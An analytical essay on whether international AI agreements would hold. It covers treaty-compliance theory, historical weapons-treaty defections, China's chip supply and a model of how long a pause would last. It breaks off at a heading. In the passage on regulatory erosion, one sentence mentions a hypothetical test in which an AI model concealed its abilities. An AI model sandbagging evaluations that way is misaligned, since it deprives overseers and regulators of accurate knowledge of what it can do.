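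A state's lack of capacity to comply matters most when the treaty's real targets are private firms. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a government that agrees to cut sulphur emissions has to pass laws, regulate power stations and change what people drive, and it may try hard and still fail. A compute cap is closer to a sulphur treaty, because companies own most of the chips.

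Neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains every failure, though. The parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution never disagreed about what its text required and had enough time to carry it out, but some still missed their targets. Statistical tests found no sign that states with greater political capacity complied better.

### Why high compliance may only mean easy treaties

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties, but they doubt that this proves much, because most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway.

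They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her district and 15 in one that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't considered that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty. In their model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5% cut needs a threat of two periods of retaliation. A cut of about 37% needs a threat of permanent retaliation,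 and no threat can sustain a larger cut.

The model is close to the repeated game in the previous section but adds the treaty's ambition as a variable. It suggests that governments that can't threaten much punishment will tend to agree on small cuts and then comply with them. A high compliance rate therefore wouldn't show that punishment was unnecessary.

To see whether real treaties fit this pattern, Downs and colleagues reviewed the arms-control agreements the United States had made since 1945. Most were shallow. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly its existing level. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers but still allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

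Some later treaties required much deeper cooperation. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the START treaty of 1991 cut the warheads it covered by about 40%. Neither had strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This argument is more convincing for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty, signed four years before. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty, with American inspectors watching. The only penalty it faced for cheating was that the United States might rearm, so deep cooperation is possible without formal sanctions, though it is rare.

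If Downs and colleagues are right, demanding treaties should also produce more deliberate cheating. Their main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the world's largest navies. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20% larger than announced, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

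Two of their other naval examples are weaker. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, but it relied on a clause allowing 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. The dispute was over interpretation, much as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

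The history of oil pollution by tankers supports both schools. Between 1954 and 1978, ships discharged three to thirty times as much oil at sea as an international limit allowed. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors can easily see whether a ship has the right tanks, which supports Chayes and Chayes's call for more transparency. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day, which supports the case for enforcement.

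Downs and colleagues showed that a high compliance rate is no evidence that states can do without punishment, though they did not show that punishment causes compliance. Their finding matters for AI because a long halt to frontier training would require states to depart much further from current plans than most of the treaties the researchers listed did.

### The dispute over IMF commitments

Even a demanding treaty may attract mainly states that already intended to behave as it requires. The best-studied example is Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, so if a local firm owes money for imports, the authorities must let it get the foreign currency to pay. Each IMF member decides when to accept and cannot formally withdraw afterward. The Fund does not directly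 reward states for accepting or penalize them for declining.

Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that accepting Article VIII changes what governments do, because a government that signs risks its reputation with traders and investors, who can take their business elsewhere if it reneges. Simmons found that signatories were up to 27% less likely than other states to restrict payments, after controlling for measurable differences such as economic growth. Governments were also more likely to comply if others in their region did, which makes sense if investors compare neighbours.

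von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Each observation is one country in one year. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations, or 26%. For non-signatories the figure was 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%.

Selection alone could produce a gap of 50 percentage points, even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose that 50 governments favour open payments and restrict them in only 20% of years, that another 50 restrict them in 80%, and that signing would change neither rate. If only the first 50 sign, signatories will restrict payments 60 percentage points less often than the others.

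The timing suggests that many states had begun to comply with Article VIII before they signed it. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In a statistical analysis, states within four years of signing behaved no differently from those that had already signed. The IMF's practice helps explain this, since its staff usually urged members to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII.

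Researchers can control for growth or currency reserves, but they cannot directly measure how strongly a government believes in open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations, covering which states sign, which signatories restrict payments and which non-signatories do, and tested whether the unexplained part of the decision to sign was correlated with the unexplained part of the decision to restrict. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was −0.53 for signatories, meaning that the unmeasured qualities that made a state more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. The correlation for non-signatories was −0.34, which was not statistically significant. Von Stein concluded that, after allowing for these hidden differences, the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

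Von Stein doubted that states removed their restrictions early because they knew they would soon have a reputation to protect. If they had, the treaty would deserve some credit for changes that came before it. One reason for the doubt was that states behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards. A government that had reformed to protect its reputation would have had little reason to relax just after putting it at stake by signing.

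In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and constrain them, so evidence of the first effect does not rule out the second. They also objected that von Stein's model depends on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, and argued that selection explains little of the difference between the two sets of results. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren later found that the effect of signing depended on whether a country's executive had shifted to the left or the right, so a treaty may constrain one government more than its successor.

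The size of the treaty's effect is still disputed because estimates depend on assumptions about things nobody measured. Much of the improvement came before states signed, and the timing evidence shows this without an elaborate model.

A treaty that mainly attracts well-behaved states can still be useful, because investors can learn something about a government from its decision to sign. This would help less for AI, because an agreement needs both the United States and China whatever their intentions, so it has to restrain them, not just identify which of them is already cautious. If China signed a compute cap after a chip shortage had slowed its training anyway, its first years of compliance would be weak evidence of what it would do once the shortage ended. A drafter should therefore compare each state's compliance with what that state was planning before the talks began.

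### How often states withdraw

Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) criticises theorists for treating cooperation and defection as a state's only choices. A state that withdraws as the treaty allows faces different penalties and reputational damage from one that cheats. Helfer counted roughly 1,550 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004.

From 1945 to 2010, in a smaller set of 2,579 multilateral treaties, states deposited 74,255 ratifications and left unilaterally only 572 times, or less than one exit for every hundred ratifications. Exits also tend to follow one another. Only 222 of the 572 were the first from a treaty, which suggests that if one important state left an AI agreement, others could follow.

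Some states leave to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in the 1980s, and rejoined both after pressing them to change. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992, helped found a rival body, and returned ten years later. A state that announces it is leaving an AI agreement might likewise be trying to renegotiate it, although the other parties would have to decide quickly whether to believe that.

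The low rate of exit is only mildly reassuring. It averages nuclear treaties with treaties that states have little reason to leave. It also omits secret violations, bilateral treaties such as the ABM and INF treaties, and political commitments such as the Iran nuclear deal.

### Six defections compared

The defections in the table all involve weapons agreements, whose stakes come closest to those of advanced AI. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The 1997 landmine convention bans anti-personnel mines.

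| Agreement and defector | Years from entry to defection | What had changed | Secret or open | How others found out | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention: Soviet Union | 0 | Little; the weapons programme was expanding when the convention took effect in 1975 | Secret | Defectors, from 1989 | The US and Britain pressed Moscow privately; Russia admitted the programme in 1992 |
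| NPT: North Korea | About 7 to the first evidence of cheating, 17 to withdrawal | Its Soviet patron had collapsed; a 1994 deal with the US broke down in 2002 | Secret, then open | Inspectors' samples in 1992, US intelligence, then its own announcement in 2003 | Offered aid and talks, then imposed UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test |
| ABM Treaty: United States | 29 | The Soviet Union had dissolved; Washington feared missiles from smaller states | Open and lawful | Six months' notice in December 2001 | Russia objected and abandoned the START II treaty, but still signed a new arms treaty |
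| INF Treaty: Russia, then United States | About 20 to Russia's alleged violation, 31 to US withdrawal | States outside the treaty, above all China, had built such missiles | Russia in secret, which it denies; the US openly | US intelligence; public accusation in 2014 | The US protested for five years, then left in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal: United States | 2 | A new president opposed it | Open | Announcement in May 2018 | European states tried to save it; Iran complied for about a year, then exceeded the limits in steps |
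| Landmine convention: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland | About 12 to 22 | Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 | Open and lawful | Formal notices in 2025 | Other parties expressed regret but imposed no penalties |

#### Cases that fit the claim

The landmine withdrawals fit the claim best. Russia never joined the convention, and its invasion of Ukraine made mines more valuable to the states on its border. An observer who knew this in 2022 could have predicted that some of them would leave, though Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Ukraine could not complete a lawful withdrawal while at war, so it announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

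The American exit from the ABM Treaty also fits this pattern, except for its timing. The treaty lost much of its value to the United States when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, but the country stayed in for another ten years and left only under a president who wanted missile defences. A change in a state's interests may make an exit likely without determining when it happens. Elections and changes of leadership could therefore threaten an AI agreement as much as new technology.

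The INF Treaty fits this pattern for both parties. The United States and Russia each had a growing reason to want the missiles it banned, since China and others could build them freely. According to the United States, Russia tested a banned missile while staying in the treaty, which kept the limits on American missiles in place. The United States withdrew five years after publicly accusing Russia. A response that slow would come too late if an AI system could bring a decisive advantage in less than five years.

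The Soviet biological weapons programme fits too, although the Soviet Union hardly complied. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process and that defectors exposed the programme. The first senior defector, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect. In the previous section's repeated game, with an annual discount factor of 0.9, a state gained by cheating once detection took seven years or more.

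It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained, since it already had nuclear weapons and the United States had renounced biological ones in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who left for the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the renunciation. If Soviet leaders didn't either, they would have expected to be complying alone. Inspections in both countries might have corrected that belief and made Soviet cheating harder. Most other parties seem to have kept the ban without inspections, though Downs and colleagues would probably say those states had never wanted the weapons.

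#### Cases that depend on how one defines interest

North Korea is harder to classify. It joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure and in return for a promise of nuclear power reactors, which never arrived. It had little left to gain from membership, but leaving brought isolation and, later, severe sanctions. Leaving served North Korea's interests only if its rulers valued nuclear weapons more than trade and aid. Their later conduct suggests that they did, but it is circular to infer that preference from the decision to leave and then use it to explain the decision. To predict the withdrawal, an analyst in 1985 would have needed separate evidence, such as North Korea's fear of American attack.

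The American exit from the Iran deal is the hardest case to explain by self-interest. Iran was complying, according to international inspectors' reports cited by Wasil and colleagues. By leaving, the United States risked losing Iran's restraint, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreed level. The Trump administration argued that the deal did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored its missiles and its part in regional conflicts. It hoped sanctions would produce a better deal, but they did not.

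The United States left a deal that served its interest, if "interest" means national security as most of its European allies understood it. If it means whatever the president preferred, the claim that states comply only while it serves their interests is true but almost empty. The previous section's method, which uses the payoffs as the government itself sees them, avoids this problem only if someone records those payoffs in advance. Someone could have done so here, because Trump had attacked the deal throughout the 2016 campaign. A drafter assessing an AI agreement should therefore estimate payoffs for the opposition leaders who might take over, as well as for the government that signs.

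#### What six chosen cases cannot show

All six cases were chosen because a state defected, so they can suggest why agreements fail but not how often. Estimating that would also require cases in which a state's interests changed in the same way but it stayed. Examples include Norway and the United States, which kept the ABM Treaty between 1991 and 2001 without a Soviet rival. If such cases are common, a change of interest is a much weaker warning sign than the table suggests.

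The sample also contains only violations that were discovered or that the United States publicly alleged. An undiscovered programme would count as compliance in every data set. Among the known cases, inspectors were the first to discover the violation only in North Korea. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, American intelligence identified the Russian missile, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before the nuclear deal.

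How long the agreements in the table lasted is also a poor guide to how long an AI agreement would last. Four of the six survived for more than a decade before the defector withdrew, but the weapons they covered changed slowly. AI capability could change more in two years than missile technology did in twenty.

### After New START expired

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Its terms permitted one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on schedule on 5 February 2026.

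Verification had already stopped by then. The United States and Russia had paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The US State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but it could not be sure without inspections.

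In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but the treaty expired without a formal agreement to keep the limits. Trump then called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

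Russia defected from New START's verification rules when it suspended the treaty in 2023. The treaty's expiry in 2026 was not a defection, because neither side was still bound by it. Any restraint after that could mean that each government feared the other's response, or that neither wanted more deployed warheads at the time. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until one government wants to build up.

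Losing inspectors would weaken an AI agreement more than a nuclear arms treaty. Loading extra warheads onto a large missile force takes months or years, and each side can still watch the other's silos and submarine bases by satellite. Satellites can show that a data centre is using electricity, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model.

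## Identifying when the incentive to defect is strongest

The earlier calculations used constant payoffs. In a real agreement, payoffs would change as inspectors arrive, chip factories open, governments lose office and the end date approaches. A drafter therefore has to estimate each state's payoffs at several dates and work out whether the state would gain more at each date by cheating then or by waiting.

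### While the talks are going on

Governments can prepare for an agreement before it exists without breaking it. A government that expects a cap on chips has a reason to buy as many as it can before the cap applies, and one that expects a cap on training runs has a reason to finish its largest run first.

How much a state gains by buying chips during negotiations depends on the treaty's baseline. Suppose two states own a million AI chips each, the talks last eighteen months, and the treaty then freezes each state's stock at its level on the day the treaty takes effect. A state that doubles its stock every year would enter with about 2.8 million chips. A state that stopped buying when the talks opened, as a gesture of good faith, would be held to one million. Both will probably keep buying, so the prospect of a freeze speeds up the buildup. Setting the baseline at the opening of the talks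 would remove the reward for declared purchases but not for hidden ones.

Companies respond to expected limits without instruction from their governments. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese technology firms were stockpiling South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, because they expected American export controls.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending, but it places no such duty on a state that is still negotiating. A government could therefore legally double its chip orders in the week before the signing ceremony.

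### Between signature and working verification

Just after signing, the parties have promised restraint but can't yet check on each other. A cheater benefits from the others' restraint and runs little risk of discovery. It may also be able to hide a cluster of chips permanently, because inspectors usually begin with what a state declares and may never have a reason to look for a cluster missing from the first register. North Korea went without comprehensive inspections for about its first seven years in the NPT, and the inspectors' samples then suggested that it had separated more plutonium during that time than it admitted.

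In the breakout model, with a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a second hidden year lowers the minimum chance of success that makes cheating worthwhile from 44% to 38%. The extra year of training has a larger effect on the government's actual chance of success. A government that put its chance at 20% after one undetected year and 45% after two would comply if it expected inspectors within a year, and cheat if it expected them in two.

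Even a government that intends to comply may keep a secret reserve of chips in case the other side is cheating. That government is then violating the agreement, and the other side will see the reserve as a violation if they find it.

### The dispute over early defection

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, published a plan called *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Phase 0 would use prohibitions and licensing rules to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and Phase 1 would create international institutions to keep those controls in place. In 2025, a critic who tested the plan against Chinese politics objected that it addresses defection by states only in Phase 1, once the treaty system already exists. The critic called defection an immediate problem and wanted the plan to offer inducements, such as access to chips and a share of the benefits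 of AI, from the start.

The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* mostly supports this reading. In Phase 1, ControlAI tries to ensure that the controls "do not collapse under geopolitical rivalries". The 20 years of safety in Phase 0 depend on "correct execution", which excludes the possibility that a government decides not to carry out the measures. But the 20 years refer to how long Phase 0 should prevent superintelligence. The summary does not call for governments to wait that long before starting Phase 1, so the gap between the start of the two phases could be short.

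A reviewer credited another entry in the same exercise, Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), with also pointing out that states had little incentive to join the Phase 0 treaty system. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had already considered inducements in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty he co-wrote. It includes benefit-sharing in its articles and borrows from the NPT, under which states that give up nuclear weapons can expect help with civilian nuclear technology.

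One reason to expect little early defection is that governments join when it suits them, and their interests seldom reverse within a few months. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, goes further and says no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has proposed an agreement to halt work on superintelligence. It argues that the agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter the rest. Members would get chips to run existing AI models, while any state that refused to join or left would go without them or risk having coalition members disrupt its projects.

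Von Stein's finding that governments tend to sign a treaty once they already behave as it requires also supports this argument. The argument works well for a government that signs because it fears AI, but less well for one that signs to slow a rival. Such a government benefits most from joining when nobody can check on it, as with the Soviet Union and the ban on biological weapons. Miotti's claim also persuades only governments that share his view of the danger. A government that believes it can control a superintelligent system doesn't think it is building something that could wipe out humanity.

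The critic's historical examples, which include North Korea's exit from the NPT and the United States' exit from the ABM Treaty, don't show that early defection is likely either, because each state left years after joining. They do give drafters a reason to plan from the start for defection, because a state that has grown stronger will demand more in return for staying.

### Erosion in the first years

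Once inspections work, a government will find it harder to hide a large project of its own, and the leaders who negotiated the agreement may still be in office. In the meantime, compliance can weaken if regulators enforce the rules less strictly. *A Narrow Path*, as the critic describes it, relies on national regulators independent enough of politicians to stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party leadership and tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow its priorities. Under pressure, a regulator might overlook a laboratory's underreported training run, and later a test in which a model concealed its abilities. After enough small concessions, the regulator either doesn't know what the laboratory is building or has reasons to keep quiet about it.

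Local officials have their own reasons to ignore violations, since the central government rewards them for growth and investment. Shenzhen gave some 40 firms nearly 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in "training power vouchers" in March 2025, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. A city that has paid for a company's computing power is unlikely to welcome an inspector who wants to shut it down. The critic compares this with the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, when officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. That changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

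At this stage the Chinese state hasn't decided to defect, but defecting has become an easier decision. When ministers learn of the violation, the forbidden model already works and a provincial government wants to keep it. They can close the project, causing a public scandal and losing a valuable system, or they can say nothing, in which case the state is violating the agreement too.

The critic's evidence comes from past failures of Chinese regulation in smog, finance and electricity, so it doesn't show how an AI treaty would fare. The critic also thinks China could comply. International inspectors already work alongside Party-led agencies in its civil nuclear industry, and a firm order from the central leadership could make laboratories comply.

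### When a dependent state can make its own chips

The critic expects the biggest challenge when China no longer needs foreign chips. The critic's qualitative payoff grid compares a chip-dependent state with a self-sufficient one. The dependent state has a lot to lose by defecting because it wants to keep its reputation and its access to foreign markets. The self-sufficient state loses less, especially if enforcement is weak or slow. The critic counts China today as dependent and the United States as self-sufficient.

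The repeated game gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose the self-sufficient state has the original payoffs, while the dependent state gets only 4 from cheating instead of 5, because it has fewer chips to cheat with, and 0 after discovery instead of 1, because its suppliers cut it off. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement survives a detection delay of up to 13 periods with the dependent state but only 6 with the self-sufficient one. An inspection system that was fast enough when the agreement was signed could therefore become too slow if the dependent state became self-sufficient, even if the inspectors worked just as well as before.

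Dependence on foreign chips restrains a state in two ways, because suppliers can threaten to stop selling to it and a shortage of chips limits what it could achieve by cheating. The threat works only while suppliers are still selling, and American export controls have already removed much of this leverage over China. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that market share in China has collapsed for Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The United States could restore the threat by selling China advanced chips again, but those sales would ease the shortage.

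#### China's chip supply in 2026

Chinese firms are making many more AI chips than they did a few years ago. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, expects about $12 billion in AI processor revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reports. It planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Its competitor Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warns that it must compete with Huawei for space in the same factories.

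Those factories belong to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Huawei's processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in each chip, would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. Judged on silicon alone, China looks close to self-sufficient.

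Memory is a much tighter limit. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two gaps puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

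These figures compare two companies, not two countries. China also has other chipmakers, imported stocks and computing power rented abroad, while American firms also use chips that Google designs. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* gives a similar picture of China as a whole, reporting that access to advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging remains severely constrained and that the gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply is still widening.

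Predictions of self-sufficiency often refer to market share, which doesn't measure total computing power. Morgan Stanley expects domestic suppliers to meet 86% of China's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*, a secondary source. China could reach that share with chips much slower than Nvidia's. A threat to cut off foreign chips would then have little force, although China might still lack the computing power to win an AI race.

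Huawei hopes to make up for its slower chips with LogicFolding, a design that stacks circuits vertically, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it in an Ascend chip until 2030. On this evidence, a shortage of chips will probably restrain China until at least 2028, and perhaps into the 2030s. A 20-year moratorium signed in 2027 would last until 2047, so the shortage might end with most of the moratorium still to run.

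The gap between Chinese and American AI models has been narrower than the gap in chips. In 2025 the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were catching up with much larger Western models despite being trained with far less computing power. China might therefore need fewer chips for a successful breakout than the hardware figures suggest, though it would still need large numbers of them to run many copies of the resulting system.

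### Why an expected shift in power matters before it happens

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a declining state may attack while it is still strong, even if both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain, because the rising state can't commit to not demanding more once it is stronger. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power that no bargain can accommodate.

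Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100, which a leader and a follower can share under an agreement. They could race instead, which would cost each of them 10 and give everything to the winner. The leader has an 80% chance of winning a race today, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from racing. In five years the follower will have its own chips and an even chance of winning, so it will then expect 50 − 10 = 40. To hold throughout, an agreement would have to give the leader at least 70 and the follower at least 40, a total of 110, but there is only 100 to share.

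The follower could promise to accept 30, but in five years it could get 40 by breaking that promise, so the leader doesn't believe it and races today. The leader then expects 70 and the follower only 10. They could avoid the race if the follower gave the leader 10 in advance, which would leave the leader with 70 and the follower with 30. But the follower would need to have something worth 10 that it could hand over now.

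A smaller shift causes no such problem. If the leader's chance of winning will fall only to 60%, the follower will need 30 later, and the two can agree on a split of 70 and 30. In this example the agreement can survive a fall of up to 20 percentage points, because a race would waste 20. (The sums ignore discounting.)

The leader is most tempted to defect before the follower catches up, and the follower is most tempted afterward. ControlAI's critic is right that a state could defect early, but that state may be the United States. Capping training runs wouldn't remove the incentive to defect, because both states could keep building chip factories and the follower could still catch up.

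### The United States as leader

The United States is less self-sufficient than the critic suggests. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. IEEE ComSoc reports that OpenAI ordered high-bandwidth memory from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung for a data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates. If Taiwan and South Korea joined the agreement and were willing to stop supplies to a violator, they could restrain the United States, but Washington might doubt the threat because both rely on American military support. China also has some leverage through rare earths, whose export it restricted in 2025.

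During the talks, the United States has the most to gain from a freeze at existing levels, because its companies can buy more chips than anyone else. After signing, it would find secrecy harder than China would. American data centres attract journalists and local planning disputes, and listed companies must tell investors about large spending. A classified programme could avoid some of this attention. Once the agreement is in force, the main temptation for the United States is to use its lead before China catches up. MIRI acknowledges the objection that countries won't want to give up a lead only to see less cautious countries overtake them.

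Given the chip figures, that temptation is fairly weak for now. If Huawei's output is still only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, the American government would lose little by waiting until then to decide whether to leave the agreement. It would have more reason to worry if Chinese memory production grew faster than expected, or if the United States had agreed to sell China advanced chips as an inducement to join. Those sales would give China something to lose, but they would also help it compete sooner, which would give the United States a reason to leave before then.

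### Near a decisive capability or the end date

A state has the most to gain from cheating when it is close to building an AI system that would let it overpower its rivals. In the breakout model, a government that valued lasting dominance highly enough would cheat even for a modest chance of success. Economic penalties would probably do little to deter a state at this stage, because leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years might accept enormous losses for a chance to have it first.

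Governments may not know when they have reached this point. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, an essay advocating a shared international AI programme, suggests that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. A state that fears permanent subordination might therefore act too soon rather than too late, perhaps by military means. A working agreement should keep both sides away from this point, although better algorithms would let a violator reach it sooner.

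If an agreement has a fixed end date and both states expect to race once it expires, the threat to end it early weakens every year. The table assumes that both states race after expiry, with the original payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 and an annual discount factor of 0.9.

| Years left in the agreement | Longest detection delay at which complying still pays |
|---|---|
| No end date | 6 years |
| 20 | 5 years |
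| 10 | 3 years |
| 5 | 2 years |
| 3 | 1 year |
| 2 | None, even if detection takes only one year |

A six-year detection delay is just short enough for an open-ended agreement to hold, but it is too long for a 20-year moratorium, even on its first day. The table's figures also depend on each state expecting the other to comply until the end. If both realise that they would gain by cheating in the last two years, neither will expect the other to comply then, so the agreement in effect ends two years early. The same reasoning then applies to the two years before that and, in theory, all the way back to the start.

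Real governments probably would not reason that far ahead, and the problem shrinks if they expect something better than a race when the agreement ends. Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* could help. If scientists have found a way to keep powerful AI under human control by the end of the moratorium, the parties could agree to develop it together. If they haven't, each government would have to negotiate an extension with a rival that may already be preparing to race.

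## Calculating how long a pause agreement can hold

Even if two states stop improving their AI systems, their growing stocks of chips can bring them closer to the point where one of them could cheat successfully. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long a pause could last under those conditions, and gets just under nineteen months in the main example. Gan offers the calculation as a test for any pause agreement, including Plan A, a proposal from the American forecasting group AI Futures Project for a five-year pause by the United States and China.

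Gan assumes that the leader stops when its AI can do the work of machine learning engineers. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The follower stops six months behind.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Its companies may adopt the leader's published methods, train their models on the output of the leader's models, or steal the models. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

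Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace when the leader halts. It might seem that the follower would need six months to catch up, but it loses speed as the gap narrows. If its own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

ln(1 + *u*) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its initial progress from its own research. (This δ has nothing to do with the discount factor in the repeated game.)

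If δ is about 13% and *u* is about 3.9, the follower initially closes the gap at 17% a month, with only about 3 percentage points coming from its own research. Because this rate falls over time, catching up takes twelve months rather than the six it would take at the initial rate. After six months, 31% of the gap remains, and the follower closes the rest mostly through its own research.

The twelve months are an input to the model. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group presents both figures as rough. Gan took a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time and worked backwards to find the share of the follower's progress that must come from diffusion. The full model, in which research speeds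 up over time, gives 81%. The simpler formula gives 80% for the same six-month lead, 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. This share matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it directly.

### How growing compute shortens the response window

Under the agreement, both states stop research that would make their AI more capable, but they continue safety research, serve customers with existing models and install more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the chips make research twice as fast. A secret programme that begins a year into the pause therefore starts with twice the research capacity of one that begins on the first day, while the gap to the leader's frozen system has not grown.

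The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Gan treats the response window for a secret advance as the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its research. A treaty that required inspectors to find any violation within ten months would be good enough at first. But if the follower began cheating at month 12, inspectors who took ten months would find the violation more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

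Nuclear negotiators use a similar measure called breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable AI pause, takes the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as its precedent. The deal capped the number of centrifuges Iran could run and the enriched uranium it could keep, so Iran's breakout time stayed roughly stable while it observed the limits. Gan's pause is more like a deal that bans enrichment but lets Iran install new centrifuges every month.

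### The four payoffs

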